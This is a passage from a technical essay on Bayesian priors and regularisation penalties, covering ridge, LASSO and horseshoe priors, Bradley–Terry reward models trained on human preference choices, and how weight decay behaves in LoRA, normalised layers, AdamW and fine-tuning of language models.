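wⱼ ~ N(0, g²uⱼ²)

Here g is a scale that all the weights share, and uⱼ comes from a half-Cauchy distribution, which usually gives moderate positive numbers but occasionally very large ones. For a given uⱼ, this is ridge with a noise variance of 1, which removes a fraction 1/(1 + g²uⱼ²) of the reading. If g = 1, the prior distribution of that fraction is shaped like a horseshoe, with most of its probability near 0 and 1, so the prior favours removing either almost none of the reading or almost all of it. A Laplace prior is also a Gaussian with a random scale, but the distribution of its fraction peaks near a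 quarter, which is too little shrinkage for weights that are zero and too much for large ones.

The horseshoe density is infinite at zero and its tails fall only as fast as 1/w², whereas the Laplace density is finite at zero and has exponential tails. The horseshoe therefore leaves large readings almost unchanged, while the LASSO shifts them all by the same amount. Bhadra and colleagues report that both the posterior mean and the posterior as a whole come close to the best possible rate if g suits the proportion of nonzero weights or if the analyst estimates g from the data.

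The horseshoe prior's density is infinite at zero, so the posterior density is too, and the "most probable" weights are all zero regardless of the data. Analysts therefore use the posterior mean instead of the peak. The mean is never exactly zero, so choosing predictors takes a separate rule. Bhadra and colleagues describe one that keeps a predictor if the prior shrinks its estimate by less than half.

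The infinite density may not be essential. In *Singularities in Bayesian Inference*, De Iorio, Heinecke and colleagues (2025) compared a large family of continuous priors and found that those with and without an infinite density at zero often shrink weights in much the same way if their tails and a few other features are similar. They argue that researchers have paid too much attention to the behaviour near zero and too little to the tails.

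### A defence of the peak

Statisticians who prefer the posterior mean often object that the MAP estimate minimises no sensible loss. The textbook justification uses a loss of 0 if the estimate falls within a small distance of the truth and 1 otherwise, then lets that distance shrink to zero, so that a small error counts as much as a large one.

Burger and Lucka (2014), in *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors*, found a better justification. It applies to every log-concave prior, which includes the Gaussian and the Laplace but not the horseshoe. For one weight with a Laplace prior, their loss for estimating ŵ when the truth is w is

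(ŵ − w)²/σ² + (2/b)(|ŵ| − sign(w)·ŵ)

The first term is squared error. The second is zero if the estimate has the right sign and grows with the size of the estimate if the sign is wrong. In the earlier example with a reading of 0.4, the posterior mean is 0.15, but the probability that the weight is positive is only 59%. Choosing 0.15 over 0 would reduce the expected squared error by 0.02 but add 0.35 to the expected loss for a wrong sign. Zero is therefore the better estimate under this loss, and the LASSO also returns zero.

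For other log-concave priors, the second term is proportional to a Bregman distance. This is the gap between the penalty at ŵ and a straight-line extrapolation of the penalty from w. When the penalty is a square, the Bregman distance is a squared distance, so the whole loss is a form of squared error and the posterior mean minimises its expected value. That is why the posterior's peak and mean coincide for a Gaussian prior.

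Burger and Lucka also proved that the posterior mean has the lower expected error in any squared distance and the MAP estimate has the lower expected error in the Bregman distance, so the better estimate depends on which error the analyst wants to minimise. Gribonval and Nikolova find this unsatisfactory because the Bregman loss contains the prior, which makes the analyst's goal depend on her beliefs about the data. They would rather choose the task first and the model of the data separately. Burger and Lucka see the dependence as an advantage, since people choose a penalty to bring out the features they care about. In one of their tests, on a blurred image of small bright spots, the MAP estimate under an L1 prior separated the spots, while the posterior mean smeared some of them together. They acknowledge that none of their test images looked like a draw from the prior, so the test supports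 the MAP estimate as a practical tool more than it supports the Bayesian reading.

The mean is also plainly the wrong choice for some problems. Gribonval and Nikolova mention phase unwrapping, in which angles that differ by whole turns are equivalent. The posterior has several equally good peaks, and their average can be an angle that fits the data badly. But the peak can move when the analyst describes the same model with different parameters, which becomes a serious problem for neural networks.

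### Penalties that need no prior

An analyst can also judge a penalty by the errors in the estimates it produces, without using a prior. Hoerl and Kennard's proof that some positive λ improves on least squares needs no prior, because it holds for any fixed true weights.

Someone who does want a Bayesian argument for ridge needs much less than a Gaussian prior. Suppose the weight comes from any distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the estimate must be a fixed multiple c of the reading. Its average squared error is

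c²σ² + (1 − c)²τ²

which is smallest at c = τ²/(τ² + σ²). This is the ridge estimate with λ = σ²/τ². The shape of the prior doesn't enter at all, which is why ridge had an error of exactly 0.50 under the Laplace prior above. A Gaussian prior is only necessary for the further claim that no other estimate, linear or not, would have a lower average error.

Cosmologists have disputed whether using the L1 penalty commits you to a Laplace prior. Some had used the penalty to fill in missing parts of maps of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Others objected that this meant assuming a Laplace prior, when the standard theory holds that the radiation is Gaussian and has the same statistics in every direction. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) replied in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* that the method makes no such assumption. They pointed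 out that in compressed sensing, the L1 estimate can recover a signal exactly from far fewer measurements than unknowns if most of the signal's entries are zero, even though a Laplace distribution describes such a signal very badly.

Starck and colleagues admit there is no proof that the filled-in map keeps the statistics of the original. They add that the Gaussian method, which the critics' view favours, doesn't preserve them either. Their own method requires a few of the map's coefficients to be large and the rest to fall off quickly in size. That is still prior knowledge about the coefficients, but it isn't a probability distribution, and Starck and colleagues could check it against nine years of satellite data.

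## Does the equivalence survive when the data are choices between two responses?

The equivalence survives as long as the reward is linear in fixed features. Replacing Gaussian noise with the Bradley–Terry model changes the loss but not the argument, so a squared penalty still gives the MAP estimate under a Gaussian prior, and an absolute penalty gives it under a Laplace prior. Choices are less informative than measurements, though. They don't reveal the overall level of the scores or their units, and when everyone chooses the same response, the estimate without a penalty is infinite. The likelihood is also easier to get wrong, because it treats systematic disagreement between people as random noise.

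### The same derivation with a new likelihood

Suppose developers freeze the language model and train only the reward head, so that a response with hidden state h scores w·h. For pair i, let xᵢ be the hidden state of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The score gap is then w·xᵢ, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the observed choice a probability of σ(w·xᵢ), where σ is the logistic function. As Sun and colleagues point out, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features, a form that statisticians have used since 1973.

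With independent Gaussian priors of scale τ on the weights, minus the logarithm of the posterior is

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)) + (1/2τ²) Σⱼ wⱼ² + constant

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over the pairs. Gaussian priors therefore give the squared penalty λ = 1/(2τ²), and Laplace priors give the absolute penalty λ = 1/b. Neither formula contains a noise variance, because the loss is already a negative log-likelihood.

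The loss is convex, and the squared penalty makes it strictly convex, so there is still exactly one best set of weights. But there is no longer a formula for it. Under the Gaussian prior, setting the slope to zero gives, for each weight,

Σᵢ σ(−w·xᵢ) xᵢⱼ = wⱼ/τ²

The weights appear inside the logistic function on the left, so a computer has to find them by repeated approximation. The factor σ(−w·xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the choice the annotator did not make, and it determines how strongly each pair influences the weights. The factor is 0.05 for a choice the model predicts with 95% confidence, and it stays below 1 for even the most surprising choice. In least squares, the corresponding factor grows with the error without limit.

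A choice also gives less information than a measurement. Near the best weights, the loss has the same curvature as if each pair were a direct measurement of the score gap with noise variance 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the predicted probability of the choice. That variance is 4 when p is 50% and about 21 when p is 95%. It therefore takes at least four comparisons to match one numerical rating of the gap with noise variance 1, so it takes more data to outweigh the prior.

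### What choices leave unknown

Anything that two responses share cancels when we subtract one hidden state from the other. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as prompt length, therefore has a difference of zero in every pair. The posterior for its weight equals the prior, and both penalties set the weight to exactly zero. A zero weight here isn't evidence that the feature is unimportant. Because of the same cancellation, a single score means nothing on its own, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a 2026 paper on calibrated scores, argues that this makes it hard to set a trusted threshold above which a response counts as good.

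Priors can differ in ways that choices cannot reveal. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) studied ratings of sports teams, where each team has its own score. This is also a linear model, with one indicator feature per team. Suppose one analyst thinks the teams are all good or all bad together, so she gives every score a prior variance of 4 and every pair of scores a correlation of 0.75. Another gives the scores independent priors with a variance of 1. Whelan showed that two such priors are equivalent because games depend only on differences between teams. The analysts should therefore use the same penalty, even though they disagree about the teams.

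The units of the scores are just as arbitrary. Sun and colleagues spell out one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley–Terry model. Every response has a fixed true utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias and picks the response that seems better, and the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1. (Gaussian differences would give a close relative, the Thurstone model.) If annotators were noisier, the scale would be some larger number s:

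P(1 preferred to 2) = σ[(r₁ − r₂)/s]

Doubling every true weight and doubling s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine only w/s. If the prior for w has scale τ, the prior for w/s has scale τ/s, and the penalty strength for the rescaled weights is

λ = s²/(2τ²)

This resembles the ridge formula λ = σ²/τ², where σ² was the variance of the meter's errors. The householder with the electric heaters could measure those errors by repeating a reading under the same conditions, but repeating choices cannot separate s from τ, because careless judges choosing between very different responses produce the same data as careful judges choosing between similar ones.

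Developers in effect set s to 1, so τ depends on how predictable the choices are. If the score gaps were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, two independent annotators would agree on 59% of pairs. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would correspond to a standard deviation of about 2.4. A company that hires more careful annotators should therefore use a weaker penalty, even if its beliefs about the responses haven't changed.

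### Unanimous choices

Suppose n people compare responses A and B, and all choose A. If Δ is A's lead in score, the likelihood is σ(Δ)ⁿ, which keeps rising as Δ grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of Δ is infinite, even if n is 1. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, describes the same problem in sport, where a player who wins every game receives infinite strength. He attributes this to the flat prior implicit in maximum likelihood, which places nearly all its weight on enormous scores.

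A Gaussian prior on the gap with τ = 1 makes the estimate finite. Minus the log-posterior is now n log(1 + e^(−Δ)) + Δ²/2, which has its minimum where

nσ(−Δ) = Δ

Under a Laplace prior with b = 1, the right-hand side becomes 1 whenever Δ is positive, and the solution is

Δ = ln(n − 1)

This holds for n above 2. With one or two choices, the estimated gap stays at zero, because moving it away from zero raises the log-likelihood at an initial rate of at most n/2, which is no more than the rate of 1 at which it lowers the log prior. The table also gives each estimate's probability that the next person will choose A.

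| Unanimous choices | Gaussian prior, τ = 1 | Laplace prior, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 (60%) | 0 (50%) |
| 2 | 0.67 (66%) | 0 (50%) |
| 3 | 0.88 (71%) | 0.69 (67%) |
| 10 | 1.63 (84%) | 2.20 (90%) |
| 30 | 2.43 (92%) | 3.37 (97%) |
| 1,000 | 5.25 (99.5%) | 6.91 (99.9%) |

The Laplace prior again suppresses weak evidence and interferes less with strong evidence, though it also has twice the variance of the Gaussian prior here. Neither prior bounds the gap, which grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

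If a reward model gave every pair its own gap, this Laplace prior would ignore all the single comparisons that make up a typical preference data set. Shared features let the evidence add up. Suppose that a head has one feature, whether a response names its source, and that responses with a source win W of n comparisons against responses without one. For a positive weight, the L1 estimate satisfies

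σ(w) = (W − λ)/n

so the penalty has the same effect as persuading λ annotators to switch sides. With 60 wins out of 100 and λ = 5, the fitted probability is 55% and the weight falls from 0.41 to 0.20. At λ = 10 the weight reaches zero.

Newman prefers a logistic prior, which he derives by assuming that a player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This prior acts like imaginary data, as ridge does in linear regression. *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model* (2020) describes a family of such priors that add imaginary games to each team's record, half of them wins and half losses. Newman's version, placed on the gap between A and B, adds one imaginary choice for each response. After three real choices for A, the estimated probability of choosing A is 4/5.

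Newman's prior also shows how far the MAP estimate can move when we describe the same posterior with a different parameter. The prior is flat over p, the probability that someone chooses A, so after three unanimous choices of A the posterior density of p is proportional to p³. This density peaks at p = 100%, which means an infinite gap Δ. If we write the posterior as a density over Δ instead, it peaks at the gap where p = 80%. The posterior mean of p is 80% in both descriptions. A Gaussian prior on Δ no longer makes the peak and the mean equal, although the difference is small here. After the same three choices, the posterior for Δ peaks at 0.88 and has a mean of 0.92.

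When a model has many features, the weights can become infinite without any pair having unanimous annotators. This happens whenever some set of weights gives the chosen response the higher score in every pair, because scaling those weights up always raises the likelihood. Statisticians call such data separated. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when data are separated for Gaussian features and large data sets. If the features have no bearing on the outcomes, a finite estimate exists almost surely when there are more than two observations per feature and almost never when there are fewer. If the features do predict the outcomes, the data are easier to separate, so a finite estimate requires more observations per feature. Simulations with 4,000 observations matched the theory closely. *Finite-sample performance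 of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that the data are always separated when there are fewer observations than features.

The head of a small reward model may have 2,048 weights. By Candès and Sur's rule, a finite estimate would then require more than 4,096 pairs, though real hidden states are not Gaussian and the true threshold could differ. Training stops after a limited number of steps, so developers never see infinite weights, but without a penalty the size of the scores depends on when training stops. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that if a preference looks certain, the infinite gap between scores makes the policy overfit whatever the KL coefficient. Any proper prior on the weights avoids this infinite gap. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) similarly obtains a finite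 optimum by penalising the distance between an approximate posterior and its prior.

### When annotators disagree for a reason

A prior on the weights can't repair a wrong likelihood. The assumptions Sun and colleagues list allow annotators to disagree, but only if they do so independently from one comparison to the next. Real annotators may differ in consistent ways. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or whether the instructions asked for helpful answers or harmless ones.

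They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from wealthy families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Say that 80% of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points. But if every user chooses the response they prefer, the one that mentions the grant loses 80% of comparisons, and an unpenalised Bradley–Terry model scores it 1.39 points lower. The choices show how many people prefer each response, not how much they care. Least squares fitted to numerical utility ratings would have converged to the average utility.

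Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a model fitted with a squared penalty on the scores ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. They assumed unlimited data, a separate score for each response and comparisons between random pairs. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Someone then adds C, a copy of B with a typing error, which everyone ranks just below B. A beats B and C 60% of the time each. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, an average of 70%, so B now ranks above A.

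The result holds for every positive λ. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) derives an equation that shows why. For each response, the observed average win rate equals the win rate predicted by the fitted scores plus a term proportional to λ times the response's score. Both terms increase with the score, so the scores always rank the responses in the same order as the observed win rates. A stronger penalty pulls the scores closer together but never puts A back ahead.

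Procaccia and colleagues also proved that adding near-duplicates of existing responses can substantially change the penalised fit. Their remedy gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. In a case study with language models as annotators, it was much less sensitive to duplicates than the standard method.

Even exact win rates may not reveal the average reward. Suppose one annotator prefers A by 10 points and another prefers B by 3. Between them they choose A 52% of the time. If the first annotator preferred A by 100 points, the figure would still be 52%, but the average lead would be 48.5 points instead of 3.5. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with two such annotators, no algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed distance of the average reward, however many choices it uses. Adding a prior would still produce an estimate, but it would come from the prior rather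 than the choices.

Making the reward linear adds another problem. When each response has its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks A above B if every annotator prefers A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that a linear reward may rank B above A in the same case, because the pairs share weights and a better fit to other pairs can outweigh the error on this one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that linear rewards can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever the majority votes form a consistent one. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports that a different algorithm for fitting linear rewards produces fewer violations of both kinds than the Bradley–Terry fit, so part of the problem lies in the loss.

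### An L1 penalty on a real reward head

Whether a penalty helps in practice depends on the true weights, as it did in Tibshirani's simulated regressions. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) starts from the idea that people judge by a few attributes at a time. A buyer may choose a phone by its price and camera and ignore where it was made. If only a few features matter, estimating the weights with an L1 penalty should take fewer comparisons.

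Their theory assumes that the features are fixed and that the true reward is linear in them. It measures the average squared error in the score gaps over the observed pairs. With d features and n pairs, the best guarantee that any method can offer without further assumptions is an error of order d/n. If only k of the true weights differ from zero, the best possible order is

(k/n) log(d/k)

Achieving that error rate exactly can require trying every set of k features, which is impractical. Yao and colleagues proved that the L1 penalty comes close, with an error of order (k/n) log d, if the features are not too strongly correlated. Without that condition, the error bound they proved is of the order of the square root of this quantity, which falls more slowly as n grows. Both rates are the same as for sparse linear regression, even though each choice provides at most one bit of information.

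For 2,048 features, 100 of which matter, and 3,200 pairs, d/n is 0.64 and (k/n) log d is 0.24. This comparison is only a rough guide because the formulas leave out constants, which can be large here. Yao and colleagues treat the maximum length of a feature difference as fixed, but their correlation condition requires every feature to have an average squared difference of at least 1/2. The maximum length must therefore be at least √(d/2), or 32 for 2,048 features, which makes the constants in the faster rate very large unless the weights are correspondingly small. The theorem explains why sparsity should help but gives little indication of how much it helps a real reward model.

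Simulations by Yao and colleagues agreed with the general prediction. They generated choices from a linear reward with 100 features and repeated each experiment 20 times. The L1 penalty gave smaller errors than maximum likelihood, and its advantage was largest when few true weights were nonzero or when there were few comparisons. They had made the true weights sparse, so the simulations could not test whether human preferences are sparse.

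They used language models and two public data sets for that. The rm-static data set has 76,300 pairs of machine-written responses, and SHP contains responses written by people. They first froze Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and trained only a reward head with 2,048 weights on 800 to 3,200 pairs. The L1 penalty, whose strength they reduced as the number of pairs grew, raised accuracy on test pairs by at least 3% and left between 4% and 8% of the weights nonzero.

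This is the cleanest real test of a prior on a reward model, since the features are fixed, but the baseline was weak. With 2,048 features and at most 3,200 pairs, Candès and Sur's rule implies that the unpenalised loss had no finite minimum, so the baseline's weights depended on when training stopped. Almost any sensible regularisation might have improved on it. The listed settings also include a weight decay of 0.1, a form of squared penalty, so the baseline may not have been strictly unpenalised. Yao and colleagues compared training with and without the L1 penalty but did not include a separately tuned ridge penalty, so the gain could come from shrinkage in general rather than from sparsity. That omission matters because ridge can beat the LASSO even when the weights follow a Laplace distribution.

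The zero weights are weak evidence that few features matter. On rm-static, the share of nonzero weights rose from about 4.5% with 800 pairs (92 weights) to 7.5% with 3,200 (154 weights), and it rose by a similar amount on SHP. If a small, fixed set of features determined people's choices, the count should level off once the model had found them. The growth looks more like the result of more features passing a threshold as evidence accumulates, though 3,200 pairs may be too few to tell.

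Yao and colleagues then trained the whole network, again with the L1 penalty on the head alone. They fitted a smooth curve to accuracy on rm-static at different penalty strengths, and its peak was 0.9% above the baseline for both Llama-3.2-1B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. The best single strengths gave these average accuracies:

| Model | rm-static, baseline | rm-static, L1 | SHP, baseline | SHP, L1 |
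|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The table probably overstates the benefit of the penalty. Yao and colleagues tried thirteen strengths and report only the one with the highest accuracy, averaged over three or five runs. If all thirteen were equally good, the best would still score about 1.7 standard errors above their true average by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the penalised models beat the baseline over a wide range of strengths, but the real gain may well be below one percentage point.

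Test accuracy measures how often the chosen response gets the higher score. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not change it, even though a predicted probability of 73% would become 99.995%. During reinforcement learning, the same change would amount to dividing the KL coefficient by ten. A lead of 0.01 also counts the same as a lead of 5, so accuracy can't show whether the penalty has made the scores less overconfident, which is the main purpose of a prior when choices are unanimous. The test pairs also come from the same data sets as the training pairs, while a policy in training can produce responses unlike any of them. Yao and colleagues leave the effect on policies to future work.

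## What does a penalty on the weights mean when the whole network is trained?

A squared penalty on all of a network's weights is formally a Gaussian prior on its parameters. Writing Bayes' rule as a sum of two terms doesn't require a linear model, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026), for example, defines a reward model with a prior density over its parameters. But we can learn little about a network's scores from the Gaussian prior on its weights. In a linear model with fixed features, we can work out from the prior which scores are likely. In a network, the weights of successive layers are multiplied together, and some layers cancel the scale of the weights before them, so the same penalty can act like ridge, act like the LASSO, or have no effect on the scores. Common optimisers also change the penalty's effect.

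### One weight written as two factors

Take the smallest possible two-layer network, with one input x, a weight v in the first layer and a weight a in the second. Its score is

r = a·v·x

Only the product c = av affects the score, and many pairs of weights have the same product. For example, 2 × 2, 4 × 1 and 8 × 0.5 all make 4, but a penalty of (a² + v²)/2 charges 4, 8.5 and 32.1 for them. The cheapest pair follows from the fact that (|a| − |v|)² cannot be negative. Expanding the square gives

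(a² + v²)/2 ≥ |av| = |c|

with equality when |a| = |v|. The fit to the data is the same for every pair with the same product, so the best pair is always the cheapest, and its penalty is |c|. A squared penalty on the factors therefore acts as an absolute penalty on their product.

In the earlier one-weight problem, with a least-squares estimate z, we would now minimise

(z − av)² + λ(a² + v²)

Applying ridge to both factors of a weight c = ab gives the same c as minimising (z − c)² + 2λ|c|, where z is the unpenalised estimate, and this is the LASSO. With λ = 1, an estimate of 3 becomes 2 and an estimate of 0.4 becomes exactly 0, whereas ridge on a single weight gives 1.5 and 0.2. Writing the weight as a product of two factors therefore turns ridge into the LASSO, even though it doesn't change which scores the model can produce. With three factors, the smallest penalty for a given c is proportional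 to |c|^(2/3), which favours zeros even more strongly.

It would be natural to conclude that Gaussian priors on the factors amount to a Laplace prior on the product, but they don't. If a and v are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the density of their product is

p(c) = K₀(|c|)/π

where K₀ is a modified Bessel function. This density is infinite at zero, and for large products it falls in proportion to e^(−|c|)/√|c|. It differs from the Laplace density because it adds up all the pairs that produce c, while the penalty depends only on the cheapest one.

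The MAP estimate therefore depends on how we write the model. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and z is 3. The most probable pair of factors has a product of 2, but the most probable product is 0 whatever the data, as with the horseshoe prior. The beliefs, the data and the possible scores are the same in both descriptions, so the difference comes from the choice of coordinates. The posterior mean of the product is 1.72 in both. The peak also moved in the example of unanimous choices, when we described the posterior by a probability instead of a score gap. The problem is harder to avoid in a network, since nobody chose its parameters as natural units for a belief.

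### Low-rank adapters and attention

Products of this kind are common in language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by training relatively few parameters. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains only two thin matrices, A and B, whose product AB is added to W₀. Attention, which a language model uses to relate words to one another, depends on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix.

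For matrices, the singular values of the product take the place of |c|. The smallest squared penalty among factors with the same product equals the sum of the product's singular values, called the nuclear norm. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each training step, should therefore favour adapters that change the model strongly in a few directions over adapters that change it slightly in many.

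The full effect also depends on the path that training takes, as Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) show in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*. The two-factor model illustrates their argument. Under gradient descent with very small steps and no penalty, the difference a² − v² never changes, and for a given slope of the loss the product moves at a speed proportional to

√[(a² − v²)² + 4c²]

If the difference is large, the speed is nearly constant and the product learns like an ordinary linear weight. If the difference is close to zero, the speed is proportional to |c|, so products that are already large grow quickly while small ones hardly move, and the result is sparse. Weight decay shrinks the difference exponentially, and the difference stays small after the decay stops.

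Jacobs and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, with LoRA for 500 steps. They divided the nuclear norm of each adapter by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared singular values. That ratio is 1 for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value and 3 for one with nine equal values. More weight decay lowered this ratio, as the theory predicts. In some runs they turned the decay off after 200 steps, which let the adapter fit the data more freely while it was still relatively sparse. With an image classifier, turning off the decay partway through training could raise validation accuracy by more than 1% at similar sparsity. These networks don't strictly meet the theory's assumptions about how the factors align, so the experiments support the direction of the predicted effect more than the exact formulas.

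The lasting effect of weight decay is hard to reconcile with the Bayesian view, in which the posterior depends only on the prior and the data. In Jacobs and colleagues' theory, the outcome also depends on the total amount of decay applied before it stops, so two runs that end with the same loss and no penalty can still be biased towards different solutions.

### Weights whose size doesn't matter

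Language models contain normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, give the standard definition. Layer normalisation takes a list of numbers h, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their spread:

(hⱼ − μ)/√(s² + ε)

Here s² is the variance of the list and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm, a version that takes less compute, does not subtract the mean.

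Suppose a layer outputs 2, 4 and 6. Normalisation turns these into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If weight decay shrinks all the layer's weights tenfold, the outputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and normalisation again gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Apart from the effect of ε, the scores don't change.

A Gaussian prior on such weights gives no sensible MAP estimate. Shrinking the weights never worsens the fit and always lowers the penalty, so the posterior density keeps rising until they reach zero, where the layer stops working. If ε is negligible, the prior's scale also has no effect on the distribution of scores under the whole posterior, because the scores depend on these weights only through their direction.

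Shrinking these weights does change training. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, proved that multiplying them by a factor α multiplies the curvature of the loss along them by 1/α², so halving the weights quadruples the curvature. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the largest curvature exceeds 2. Strong decay can therefore push a network past that limit and make the loss jump suddenly. Li and colleagues saw more of these spikes as they raised the decay from 0 to 1 in a language model with 187 million parameters. In small image classifiers, the spikes appeared only with normalisation.

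The reward head is an exception, because nothing normalises its output. Halving the head's weights halves every score gap, so a penalty on them means roughly what it did in the linear model, although in practice the head's norm barely changes during training. Some designs normalise the head's weights, and the penalty then loses this meaning. *ODIN* (2024) does this to its separate quality and length heads, because setting the quality head to zero would otherwise minimise two of its loss terms.

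### What weight decay does in AdamW

With plain gradient descent, adding a squared penalty to the loss has the same effect as multiplying the weights by slightly less than 1 at each step. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, for which the two differ. Adam divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of its typical size. If the loss includes a squared penalty, Adam divides the pull towards zero by that number as well. Take two weights of equal size, one with gradients of about 10 and the other with gradients of about 1. The penalty pulls the first towards zero only a tenth as hard as the second. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately, so it shrinks both by the same fraction:

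w ← w − η·(Adam's step) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the rate at which the weights shrink. Because λ does not multiply any term in the loss, it can't be compared directly with the penalty strengths in earlier formulas.

If Adam with a squared penalty converges, it should stop where the slope of the penalised loss is zero, so the penalty still corresponds to a Gaussian prior. For AdamW, however, Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if it trains on all the data at once and converges, it reaches a candidate optimum of the *unpenalised* loss subject to every weight lying between −1/λ and 1/λ. For a convex loss, this is the true constrained minimum. With λ = 0.1, a least-squares estimate of 3 would stay at 3, and an estimate of 12 would become 10. A flat prior between −10 and 10 would give these estimates, but a Gaussian prior would not. Individual weights in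 a language model are usually far smaller than 10, so this limit would rarely matter.

The implied prior also depends on the optimiser. Muon, which many developers have adopted since 2025, updates each weight matrix as a whole. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, showed that in the long run its weight decay keeps each matrix's singular values at or below 1/λ. Even without weight decay, the optimiser affects which solution training reaches. When the network can separate the training data perfectly, Adam can bias training towards solutions whose largest absolute weight is small, but *Watch Your Step* (2026) shows that this depends on the learning-rate schedule.

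These results describe where training ends up, but real training usually stops earlier. For large language models, most evidence suggests that weight decay matters mainly for the course of training. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 774 million parameters. The gap between training and test loss stayed near zero at every strength of decay, which suggests that decay was not working by preventing overfitting. In the smaller model, an ordinary squared penalty had the same effect as AdamW's decay, so the difference between them can matter less in practice than in theory.

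Apte takes this view furthest. He made the decay shrink along with the learning rate and proved that, under standard conditions, plain gradient descent then has the same long-run guarantee for the original loss as it would without decay. In that limit the decay corresponds to no prior. It was still useful in training a model with about 932 million parameters, which reached a given validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

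Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, likewise describe decay in single-pass pretraining as mainly affecting stability and convergence. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of decay and then fine-tuned them. The models that learned new tasks best had been pretrained with decay of 0.3 to 1.0, compared with the usual 0.1, and some of them had been worse at predicting text before fine-tuning. But they also found that decay reduced overfitting, so the older explanation isn't entirely obsolete.

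It applies best when training repeats the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that more repetition required more weight decay, up to 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that weight decay had only a small and noisy effect in fine-tuning, even though data are scarce there too. It cites earlier work in which decay helped pretraining on limited data but did nothing for continued pretraining.

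### Where to centre the prior

A Gaussian prior centred on zero is a strange choice for a pretrained network, whose weights already encode grammar and facts. The developer expects most of those weights to stay close to their pretrained values, w₀, so the shifted Gaussian prior from the linear case, centred on w₀, is more natural. *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls the matching penalty L2-SP and found it much more effective than the standard penalty for fine-tuning image networks.

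The penalty's centre matters most for whatever the new data don't constrain. Ridge left the difference between the two heaters almost entirely to the prior, and fine-tuning does the same with any ability that its data don't exercise. In an extreme example from *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a network that reproduces a picture of a butterfly is trained further on only part of the picture at a time. Pulling the weights towards zero during this stage made the network forget more, probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights is to spoil the part of the picture missing from the current data.

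Language models show a slower version of this. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they produced, but lost the ability to interpret them only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. Weight decay towards zero made the models lose this ability sooner, while a pull towards the pretrained weights delayed or prevented the loss.

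Elastic weight consolidation refines the prior by giving each weight its own width. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) writes its penalty as

(λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ (wⱼ − w₀ⱼ)²

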